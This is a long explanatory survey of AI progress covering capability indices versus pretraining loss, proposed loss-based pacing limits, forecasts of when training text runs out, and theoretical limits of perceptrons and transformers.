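Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index sped up in early 2026, although the ECI should also have done so if better prediction makes models more capable. In a research note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, METR suggested that this is because models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance by writing out longer working before they answer. Benchmarks allow this, so scores can rise a lot while the base model's loss hardly changes. In OpenAI's models, the balance between progress from lower loss and progress from better use of output tokens has shifted over time.

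METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. The hypothesis easily explains the years when scores rose and loss stayed flat. It can also explain 2026, but only if gains from working longer slowed at about the time loss began to fall faster. Otherwise, the two sources of progress together should have produced a visible break in the ECI.

The clearest example of the difference is OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the two have about the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 149 on the ECI. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that frontier scores have recently risen by 16.6 points a year, so a 22-point gain amounts to about sixteen months of progress. According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning at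 Anthropic also greatly raised capability, as measured by the ECI and in other ways, while barely changing the loss.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) shows the same thing across the industry. Epoch used four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted the curves to only the earlier data, checked how well they predicted the next six months, and repeated this as it added more data.

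On the first three measures, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and progressed two to three times faster. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the precise rate is uncertain. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, or because the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Progress on other kinds of work may have been slower.

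The speed-up began in 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was hardly changing. The claim that pretraining had stalled, even if correct, would therefore have been a bad basis for forecasting AI progress in 2025. The workaround was to spend on a different stage of training, which the formula for pretraining loss doesn't cover.

The speed-up also reached companies at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist separates the ECI trend by developer. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both breaks may have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Anthropic may have adopted later. The data are sparse, but this would explain why breaks in the ECI don't line up with the break in OpenAI's loss.

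Loss is a better guide to models that have only gone through pretraining. Du (2024) compared such models on 12 sets of questions and found that loss predicted their performance regardless of their size or amount of training data. On some tasks, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, which was the same for all those tasks. Pachocki described a similar pattern, with abilities appearing at losses of 0.8 and 0.76. But knowing that such thresholds exist isn't enough to predict which ability will appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said of OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted this.

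### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that AI companies agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not train models past a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a stated milestone. He acknowledges that losses are hard to compare between companies, don't correspond to specific dangerous abilities, and miss progress made after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low they can go.

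Kaplan supports shared measures for pacing and considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He finds it less suitable as the basis for a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable. According to Lorica, Anthropic also argues that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that companies could keep developing better training methods while they waited at the limit.

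*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, examines a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no models with lower loss for at least several months. It shows that a company could cheat. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because −ln 0 is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick but might find it hard to judge subtler changes to the tokenizer, the training objective or the data.

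Larsen and colleagues also worry that algorithms companies had discovered but not used could produce a rapid jump when a limit ends, or that someone could steal them before then. OpenAI's fall in loss in 2026 may be an example of such a jump, if gw is right about the backlog. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because even a temporary delay gains time, and companies could add other limits later. They would prefer to combine it with restrictions on algorithmic research.

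How much a loss limit would slow progress depends on how quickly models improve when their loss stays the same. Ivanov estimated this from 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. He predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss, corrected for differences between tokenizers. At constant loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at constant loss was 52% as fast, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

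If the same holds for the leading closed models, a limit on loss would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, and the 19 models come from a period when nobody faced a limit. Companies that did face one would move staff and computing power into the later stages of training, which could push the figure above 52%. But those stages may also need better base models to keep producing gains, in which case the figure would be lower. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are good enough for later training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human.

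## The forecast that training text will run out

Under the scaling law, adding text lowers the loss, but developers can add it only until the supply runs out. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI (2022) expected language models to use up high-quality text before 2026. Two years later, the same six researchers moved the median date to 2028.

### Estimating supply and demand

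The 2022 estimate was based on the kinds of text that developers already used for training. In three large training sets, about half the text came from the web, usually filtered by a measure such as Reddit upvotes. The rest was mostly books, scientific papers, code and news. The estimate combined the amount of text thought to exist in digitised books, scientific papers and public code with an assumption that these would make up 30% to 50% of any high-quality collection. This gave about 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. A looser count, which included ordinary posts and pages of any quality, gave 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words, enough to last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

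They projected demand in two ways. One extended the past growth of training sets. The other started from forecasts of computing power. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, and DeepMind's 2022 research found that a developer gets the lowest loss for a given amount of computation with about 20 tokens per weight. The best number of tokens D for a computing budget C is therefore

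D = √(20C/6)

so a hundredfold larger budget calls for ten times as much text.

A simpler calculation comes close to the published dates. If S is the stock, D the largest training set so far and g the factor by which training sets grow each year, they meet after

t = ln(S/D) / ln(g) years.

| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of usable text | 9 trillion words | 300 trillion tokens |
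| Largest known training set | 2 trillion words | 15 trillion tokens |
| Yearly growth of training sets | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| Time until they meet | 2.9 years | 3.4 years |
| Resulting date | September 2025 | September 2027 |
| Published median | mid-2024 | 2028 |

The published medians differ because the authors worked with whole probability distributions and let the stock grow slowly.

In this formula, the date depends on the logarithm of the stock, so even a large error in the stock moves the date only a little. The 2024 estimate has a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, and that tenfold range shifts the date by 2.6 years. Any method that has the same effect as multiplying the available text by ten would also delay the date by 2.6 years, if demand keeps growing at the same rate.

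### Why the date moved

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why the revised estimate of the stock of text was about thirty times as large as the old one. First, other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train a better model than books and papers. Because there are far more web pages, this raised the estimate about fivefold. Second, models could train on the same text several times without much harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

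Meanwhile, demand for training text had grown roughly as the first version forecast. Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. That is more than the 2022 estimate of all the high-quality text in existence, and the release came within months of the predicted date. Training did not stop, because more text was good enough to use than the first version had estimated.

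The estimated stock of text may still be too low, since it depends on how well developers can sort the web. In *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026), a language model read raw web pages, followed a written description of useful training text, and either cleaned up or discarded each page. From the same crawl of the web, it produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM, a widely used filtered collection, and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC, which keeps more text. Models trained on the result also predicted text better than models trained on either collection. The 2024 forecast treated better selection as a minor remedy, on the grounds that its gains tend to be modest. The twelvefold gain from better text that Patel and Han measured suggests this was too pessimistic, at least for small models.

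Developers may also use up the text sooner by training smaller models on more of it. A company might do this when it expects heavy use of a model, because smaller models are cheaper to run. With five times the usual number of tokens per weight, the same computing budget uses √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, and the stock runs out a year earlier. Llama 3's 70-billion-weight model was trained at ten times the usual ratio. At a hundred times, the stock would have run out in 2025.

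### Repeating the same text

Going over a text again takes computation but no new text. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for what the extra passes are worth:

effective tokens = U × [1 + 15(1 − e^(−R/15))]

Here U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. Three repeats make a text worth about 3.7 times its length in new text, and endless repeats would make it worth 16 times its length.

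In practice, training on the same text too many times makes a model worse. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models with 300 million weights repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. The loss fell at first and then rose, because the models had begun to fit quirks of those particular passages. Larger models didn't solve the problem, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff's group had seen similar runs and left most of them out when fitting the formula.

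Kim and colleagues got further with weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every weight towards zero, which makes the model less likely to fit small details. The best strength for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With that change, bigger models were always better, although the fitted curve levelled off at a loss of 3.43. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. The loss for a very large group of 300-million-weight models would approach 3.27, which is lower than a single model of unlimited size could reach. With both methods together, 200 million tokens gave the result that would ordinarily take about a billion. In a test on mathematical text, training this way on 4 billion tokens gave better results than ordinary training on 73 billion.

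Feedbagel's *NanoGPT Slowrun Achieves 10x Data Efficiency Breakthrough in Language Model Training* describes an even larger gain from an open project. A group of models with 18 billion weights in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model learns from a billion. The group had 180 weights for every token, whereas Chinchilla had one weight for every 20 tokens. The method is suited to conditions in which computing power grows much faster than the supply of text. Kim and colleagues cite figures showing that computing power for pretraining grows fourfold a year and web text grows 3%. But both experiments used about a hundred-thousandth of the text in a frontier training run. Kim and colleagues predict from their curves that the gain will persist at larger sizes, which is a long extrapolation.

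### Text written by models

Text is not scarce if models can write it. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024. That comes to 36.5 trillion words a year, four times their original estimate of all high-quality text.

One common method is to have a model rewrite existing web pages in other forms, so that a new model has more ways to learn the same facts. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, a post on the AI site Hugging Face, says that a rewritten collection called BeyondWeb made training 7.7 times faster. That figure measures savings in computation, so it doesn't show how far rewriting would extend a fixed supply of pages.

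Training on model output can also cause model collapse, in which each model learns from the output of the one before, and the output becomes more uniform and less realistic with every generation. Variety shrinks even when the "model" is only a bell curve fitted to 100 numbers. The variance of a sample that size around its own average is, on average, 1% smaller than the true variance. If the next curve is fitted only to 100 numbers drawn from the first, it loses another 1% on average. After 100 generations, only about 37% of the original variance is left. In language, rare words, unusual opinions and obscure facts would disappear first.

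The outcome changes if some of the original data is kept. In the bell-curve example, if 50 of the 100 numbers always come from the original source, the variance stays within about 2% of its starting value no matter how many generations pass. Experiments with language models also suggest that keeping original data helps. Villalobos and colleagues list mixing in human text and using more varied output as ways to reduce the damage. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) adds that purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that includes human text.

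Model collapse is therefore a serious risk for developers who replace human text with model output, but a much smaller one for those who add model output to human text. In *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, 姚 (2026) warns that AI text now spreading across the web will contaminate future training sets. The spread of AI text will make new human writing harder to find, but companies still have the text they collected earlier, so their situation is closer to adding than to replacing.

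### Tasks with checkable answers

Model output can also teach a model something new if a reliable check removes the mistakes. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing itself, and the rules determined who won. Reinforcement learning applies the same idea to language models, with a program checking hundreds of attempts at each mathematics problem or programming task. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way in early 2025, without human-written solutions. The training raised the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

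Reinforcement learning needs problems and ways to check the answers instead of text, and it also has diminishing returns. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to give steady "log-linear" gains over many thousands of steps, which means that each further gain in score of the same size takes a constant multiple of the effort the last one took.

A harder restriction is that the model must sometimes succeed, or there is nothing to reward. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that this is why AI companies buy so many examples from human experts. Recruiters advertise for people to polish Word files, write realistic securities filings and draft market research. Each skill requires at least hundreds of experts. Outside mathematics, programming and games, checking an answer may also require an expert.

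### Why people need so much less

If a person can learn a language from a tiny fraction of the text that models use, the shortage seems to reflect a flaw in the learning method more than a limited supply of text. Patel estimates that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is 50,000 times as much at 10 trillion and a million times as much at 200 trillion.

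It isn't obvious what to count as human training data. Patel argues against counting evolution as the equivalent of pretraining, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the terabytes of weights in a frontier model. Patel accepts that evolution could still have supplied a very good learning procedure. Counting what people see and feel would bring the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but people born blind or deaf miss much of that and are no less intelligent.

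Larger models learn more from each token, so size might close the gap. The scaling law puts a limit on that. When a developer divides computation in the best way between model size and text, the size term of the loss is b/a times the text term. An infinitely large model has no size term, so it could reach the same loss with less text, by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With DeepMind's exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this is about 8.5. Patel rounds it to 10 and concludes that people are on a different curve. But the formula assumes a fixed training method. Kim and colleagues changed the method and got a fivefold gain, using a training set that happened to match Patel's figure for a human childhood. That gain is real progress but still far short of 50,000.

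Some of the gap comes from comparing different achievements. A reader of Dwarkesh Patel's blog objected that people would do much worse than language models at predicting the next token, so loss is an unfair test of how well people learn. The reader also suggested that a model may learn a new language from material in its prompt with fewer examples than a person needs. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* added that people can look for the information they lack, while a model in pretraining gets whatever is in its training data. A frontier model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which nobody does by eighteen. These points could shrink the gap considerably, but they don't explain why a trained programmer can learn another programming language from one book when a pretrained model needs a great many new examples.

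Even a huge gap may not matter commercially. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub before writing a useful program would never be worth training, because they could work on only one project at a time. An AI company pays for training once and can use the model in billions of sessions. If training cost $10 billion and the model served 100 billion sessions, the training cost would be 10 cents a session. Patel accepts this argument for common tasks, which companies can prepare for. It is weaker for jobs where unfamiliar problems keep coming up and a worker has to keep learning after being hired.

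### Whether data holds back the leading companies now

It is too early to judge the main forecast, because its 80% interval runs from 2026 to 2032. Leading companies also no longer disclose how much text they use. If training sets had kept growing 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, the largest would now hold about 155 trillion, half the estimated stock.

Spending is a partial test of the forecast. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues noted that AI companies spent far more on computing power than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. It hasn't reversed. Patel estimates that companies selling expert examples and training tasks have billions of dollars in annual revenue, while the four largest technology companies planned hundreds of billions in capital spending for 2026. But demand for data is rising quickly. 姚 reports that revenue rose 18-fold at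 Snorkel AI, which sells ready-made training data.

The steep fall in OpenAI's loss that Cotra and Denain analysed is also hard to reconcile with a severe shortage, although a larger model trained on the same text would account for some of it. Forethought judges that limited text already reduces the gains from scaling up pretraining. It thinks progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good web text, but that new methods such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. This is close to what Villalobos and colleagues expected, which was that public text would run out and developers would probably find substitutes.

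Some shortages are specific to one language or subject. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of the world's web content, and that Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. At that share, the effective stock of Chinese text would be about 4 trillion tokens, much less than Meta used for Llama 3. Forethought also sees a shortage of material on how to do AI research. There is plenty of code to learn from, but there are few records of how a good researcher decides which experiment to run, and companies may have to record their employees' screens to get such records.

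## What a neural network cannot compute: from perceptrons to transformers

Shortages of text and computing power limit what developers can train. Other limits concern what a network can compute at all, however much anyone spends on it. The most famous example comes from *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proved that a simple kind of neural network cannot do certain very easy tasks. Many people took this to mean that neural networks had no future.

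### Exclusive-or and parity

The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1957, ends in a single threshold unit. This unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold t, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and should compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Its weights w₁ and w₂ must satisfy four inequalities:

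| x₁ | x₂ | Correct output | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ t |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ t |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < t |

Adding the two middle requirements gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2t. Since t is positive, 2t is more than t, so w₁ + w₂ must be more than t. But the last row requires w₁ + w₂ to be less than t. No weights can meet all of these requirements, so training cannot find a solution.

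Minsky and Papert's deeper theorems concern a larger machine, in which each of a layer of fixed detectors reads at most k of the n input bits, and a threshold unit takes a weighted sum of their outputs. They proved that this machine can compute parity (whether the number of ones is odd) only if some detector reads all n bits. Reordering the bits doesn't change their parity, so we can average the weighted sum over every ordering without moving it to the wrong side of the threshold. This average is a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of ones. It must be below the threshold for no ones, above it for one, below it for two, and so on up to n, so it crosses the threshold at least n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross a given level at most k times, so k must be at least n.

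A network with an extra layer of threshold units can compute exclusive-or:

- Unit A outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.
- Unit B outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2.
- The output unit gives 1 if A − B ≥ 1.

A − B is 1 when one input is on and 0 when both are. The same design works for n bits, using n middle units. The first outputs 1 if at least one bit is on, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds the outputs of the odd-numbered units and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. Each middle unit takes all n bits as input, as the theorem requires.

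### What people concluded from the book

The book's proofs therefore did not rule out larger networks. Thompson and colleagues point out that Minsky and Papert mentioned longer chains of intermediate units as a possible solution. But they doubted it would lead anywhere, and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". Their forecast rested on this judgment rather than on a proof. It was wrong, since practically every neural network in use today has many layers.

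In the usual account, the book drove researchers and funders away until the 1980s, when backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate how to adjust the weights in every layer, became widely known. Historians dispute how much of the decline the book caused. Some research on neural networks continued through the 1970s. Funding for AI as a whole also became scarcer after the US Congress restricted military spending on basic research in 1969 and a critical report reached the British government in 1973. Minsky and Papert wrote in their 1988 edition that progress had nearly stopped before their book appeared, for lack of good theory. Thompson and colleagues blame a lack of computing power, and quote Rosenblatt's 1960 warning that as the number of connections grows, the burden on an ordinary computer "soon becomes excessive". If they are right, work on neural networks slowed mainly for a reason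 unrelated to the theorems.

### One pass through a fixed number of layers

Transformers have many layers, so they can compute exclusive-or. The main proofs about their limits concern depth. Computer scientists study depth with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output. If each gate runs as soon as its inputs are ready, the depth is the number of steps the circuit takes.

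Gates that compute the exclusive-or of two bits need a depth of 3 to compute the parity of 8 bits. Four gates combine the bits in pairs, two gates combine those results, and one gate combines the last two. For 1,024 bits the depth is 10. Threshold gates can take any number of inputs, so the network described above needs a depth of only 2 for any number of bits.

The class TC0 contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve when, as the input gets longer, their depth stays fixed and their number of gates grows only polynomially (as n² or n³, for example). Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in TC0. Attention computes weighted averages, and a threshold circuit of fixed depth can do the arithmetic this takes. The number of layers doesn't change with prompt length, so the total depth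 doesn't either. The proof assumes that numbers inside the network have roughly log n bits of precision for a prompt of n tokens, which is fairly realistic. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers without intermediate steps lead to the same class.

What this rules out depends on conjectures that most computer scientists believe. If they hold, no single-pass transformer can do the following for inputs of every length:

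- Follow five cups through a series of swaps. This is impossible unless TC0 equals NC1, the class of problems for circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with log n.
- Tell whether one-way streets lead from one place to another. This is impossible unless TC0 contains NL, a class of problems that need very little memory if the computer may guess.
- Solve a system of linear equations exactly. This is impossible unless TC0 equals P, the class of problems that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time.

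Merrill and Sabharwal argued that transformers can be trained efficiently on a huge scale because hardware can process all the tokens of a text at once, but that the same property makes their computations shallow. They suggested that any equally parallel design would have similar limits, and that this trade-off could be an inherent weakness of scaling up.

They also warned that the limits hold only above some input length, which the theorem doesn't give. In the cups example, that length may be enormous. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 100,000 swaps take 17 rounds. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers, which is enough for 17 rounds even if each takes five layers. If training finds this method, the theorem gives no reason to expect such a network to fail on any prompt it could realistically receive.

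### Combining two facts

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, looked for an impossible task closer to what people ask of language models. Their prompt lists the mother of each of n people, then the profession of each of n women, and asks for the profession of John's mother. Mathematicians call this function composition. One attention layer cannot reliably find the answer if

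n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p

where H is the number of attention heads (copies of the attention step that run side by side), d is the number of values each head produces, and p is the number of bits per value.

In the proof, three imaginary people each hold part of the prompt. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message, but they can't talk to each other.

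1. Grace tells Xavier that John's mother is Helen.
2. Faye doesn't know that Helen is the person who matters, so she has to send her whole list. With n possible professions there are nⁿ possible lists, and identifying one of them takes n log₂ n bits.
3. An attention layer adds up weighted values. Faye's part of the prompt therefore reaches the answer only as d sums and one normalising total for each head, which is H(d + 1)p bits.
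4. If that is too few bits, two different lists produce the same message. Xavier can't tell them apart, and will be wrong about one of them for some mothers.

A single layer with GPT-3's dimensions (96 heads of 128 values) and 16-bit numbers can pass on about 198,000 bits. The proof applies to such a layer once there are about 14,000 people. With 27,000 people and random lists, the layer would get at least a sixth of the answers wrong. But GPT-3 has 96 layers, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not hold for more than one. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the argument to a single layer of a state-space model, a rival design that does not use attention.

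Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a version for several layers that doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture. They showed that L layers cannot compose L functions in a row if Hdp is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is now the length of the prompt, while a small network with L + 1 layers can. This shows that depth can matter far more than width. But for two layers the exponent is 1/256, so with GPT-3's width the proof guarantees failure only for prompts of more than about 10¹³⁵⁵ tokens. Real models may fail on much shorter prompts, for reasons these theorems don't explain. Peng and colleagues give anecdotes of language models that failed to combine facts from short prompts.

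### Writing out intermediate steps

A chatbot doesn't answer in one pass, and Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 paper explicitly leaves out models that build on their own earlier output. If the model writes out its working, the information passes through all the layers once for every token, so the total depth grows with the length of the working. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, calculated how much this adds:

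| Steps written for a prompt of n tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems solvable with about log n bits of memory, so little or no gain |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including following the cups |
| About n² | Also whether one-way streets connect two places |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems in P |

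In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine, and attention retrieves from earlier tokens the symbol the machine last wrote at its current position. The proof requires a slightly modified transformer and an idealised form of attention. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that T steps are enough to imitate any circuit of T gates.

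The string 10110 has three ones, so its parity is odd. A network can compute this in one pass by counting the ones and then applying the threshold units described earlier. The units for "at least one", "at least two" and "at least three" output 1 and the other two output 0, so the result is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, which means odd. A model can instead work step by step, writing the parity so far after each bit, which gives 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. The last number is the answer. Each step needs only the previous result and one new bit, so the same small calculation works for a string of any length.

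With polynomially many steps, a transformer can solve the same class of problems as an ordinary computer running in polynomial time. The workaround is slow, because each step has to wait for the one before. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, n² steps would be 100 million, and Merrill and Sabharwal think a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical. The model must also avoid mistakes along the way, which the next section discusses. But many useful tasks take far fewer steps. Researchers were already prompting models to write out their working in early 2022, months before the TC0 result, so the theorem never covered the best way of using the models of its day.

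### Testing seven theories on real networks

Parity lies within TC0, and transformers can compute it in theory, but it is very hard for trained transformers. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson investigated such differences between theory and practice in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (October 2026), which compares seven theories of what transformers can do in one pass. They worked out whether each task should be easy or hard under each theory, proving new results where the literature had no answer, and then checked the predictions against real networks.

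The tasks include deciding whether all the bits in a string are 1, whether at least half are, and whether the number of 1s is odd. Others involve looking up the symbol at a given position, adding binary numbers, tracking nested brackets and finding paths in a graph. K-hop induction requires finding the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol, moving to the symbol right after it, and repeating this k times.

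Altabaa and colleagues ran three experiments:

- **Learning at one length.** They trained transformers with four layers on inputs of 8 to 256 symbols, using between 256 and 65,536 training examples, and tested them on new inputs of the same length.
- **Longer inputs.** They trained on lengths up to 32 and tested up to 256. They tried 27 designs for every task, combining three sizes of network with nine ways of representing position.
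- **Language models.** They gave the tasks to five existing models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning switched off and inputs of up to 128 symbols.

A task counted as easy if the best run or model reached 90% at the largest size, on a scale where chance is 0% for most tasks and perfect accuracy is 100%. On yes-or-no questions where guessing gets 50% right, a score of 90% means answering 95% correctly. The table shows how many predictions were correct. Its last row, which is not in the paper, gives the score for calling every task hard, as a crude comparison.

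| Theory | Main idea | One length (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16) | Language models (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | Attention can count but can't look things up by content | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | Each head picks one position; no counting in cycles | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | Fixed-depth circuits without threshold gates | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | Only a little information passes from earlier to later text | 12 | 8 | 8 |
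| TC0 | Fixed-depth threshold circuits | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | Many computers exchange limited messages | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | Training struggles if changing any bit changes the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Calling every task hard | | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP predicted the small networks' results best, but no theory predicted the language models' results as well as labeling every task hard did. One reason is that the researchers chose the tasks partly because the theories disagree about them. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to TC0, which is only an upper bound, so classifying a task as easy just means that the theorem doesn't rule it out. TC0 allowed 17 of the 19 tasks, and the small networks learned 8 of them at every length. Across the theories, predictions that a task is hard were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy.

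The errors show what the theories leave out. Star-free, AC0 and BAPO all assume that each attention head picks out particular positions, which makes it impossible to tell whether most of a long string is ones. Small transformers learned to do this, even on strings eight times as long as any they had trained on. C-RASP, by contrast, allows counting but no look-ups, so it predicts that even one hop of induction is hard, yet the small networks learned that too. Of the six theories that make a prediction for two hops, all but C-RASP predict that it is easy, but the networks learned it only for strings of eight symbols.

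### Why parity is hard to learn

Parity gives the clearest evidence that the problem is training. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, and in the runs with the largest training set, the network was trained on each one about 2,000 times on average. It had about three million weights, far more than needed to store 256 answers. Yet after training it was right on only 50% to 59% of a sample of its own training examples, when guessing would give 50%. Star-free, AC0 and C-RASP correctly predicted that parity would be hard, but apparently for the wrong reason, since they imply that the network cannot represent parity.

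Altabaa and colleagues suspect that the sensitivity theory is closest to the real cause. A function's sensitivity is the average number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped alone. Parity has a sensitivity of 101 on a string of 101 bits, because every flip changes the answer. Checking whether most of those bits are ones has a sensitivity of only about 8. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin showed in 2024 that when a transformer computes a very sensitive function, slight changes to its weights ruin the result. The good weights therefore lie in a narrow dip in the loss, which gradient descent is unlikely to find. Writing out the running parity should also help with this, because each step depends on only two bits.

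Another task shows how much the training signal matters. The small networks could not learn to tell whether a graph's list of connections contains a particular one, even though this only requires finding a match. When the researchers put the question before the list and labelled every connection as a match or not, the networks learned the task at every length except 128, where the best run reached 87%. The networks might also learn parity with a different training method, since these experiments used one fixed recipe with only about 2,000 weight updates per run.

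Without reasoning, the language models reliably solved only the two kinds of task that require detecting a single item in a list. On long inputs, they failed to identify whether most bits were ones or which symbol was at a given position, although the small networks had learned both tasks. A theory of the architecture alone can't explain this difference, because training data and tokenisation also affect what a language model learns.

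GPT-5 was already more than a year old, but when the researchers let it reason, it solved most of the tasks up to the full 128 symbols. The main exceptions were nested brackets, adding binary numbers and one of the look-up tasks. The bracket failures were probably due to an awkward answer format, and some of the addition answers ran out of space. Forecasts of GPT-5's performance with reasoning based on the single-pass theories would have been wrong about many of the tasks.

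Addition shows how easily people confuse what a network can represent with what it learns. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists multi-digit addition among the things that fixed-depth transformers cannot compute. But addition is in both AC0 and TC0, so circuit depth doesn't rule it out. The small networks did fail on long binary numbers, but their accuracy rose with more training examples and varied widely between runs, which suggests that learning was the problem. The paper also presents low scores on hard mathematics benchmarks, such as 29% on the top tier of FrontierMath, as evidence of a persistent gap in exact reasoning. Those scores were a poor guide even to the rest of 2026, when OpenAI's models solved a series of open mathematical problems.

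### Which outputs a transformer can produce

A different kind of limit concerns how many texts a transformer can write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens and 10⁵⁵ possible answers of eleven. A model that always picks the most probable token gives one answer to each prompt, so it can produce at most one in 100,000 of those answers. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, extend this argument to prompts made of arbitrary vectors instead of words. Because the network's numbers have limited precision, it can distinguish at most

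(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

prompts of m vectors, where d is the number of values in each vector, r is the largest size of those values, and ε is the smallest difference the network can detect. The length of text that such prompts can reliably produce therefore grows at most in proportion to m. Beyond that length, the share of texts within reach shrinks exponentially.

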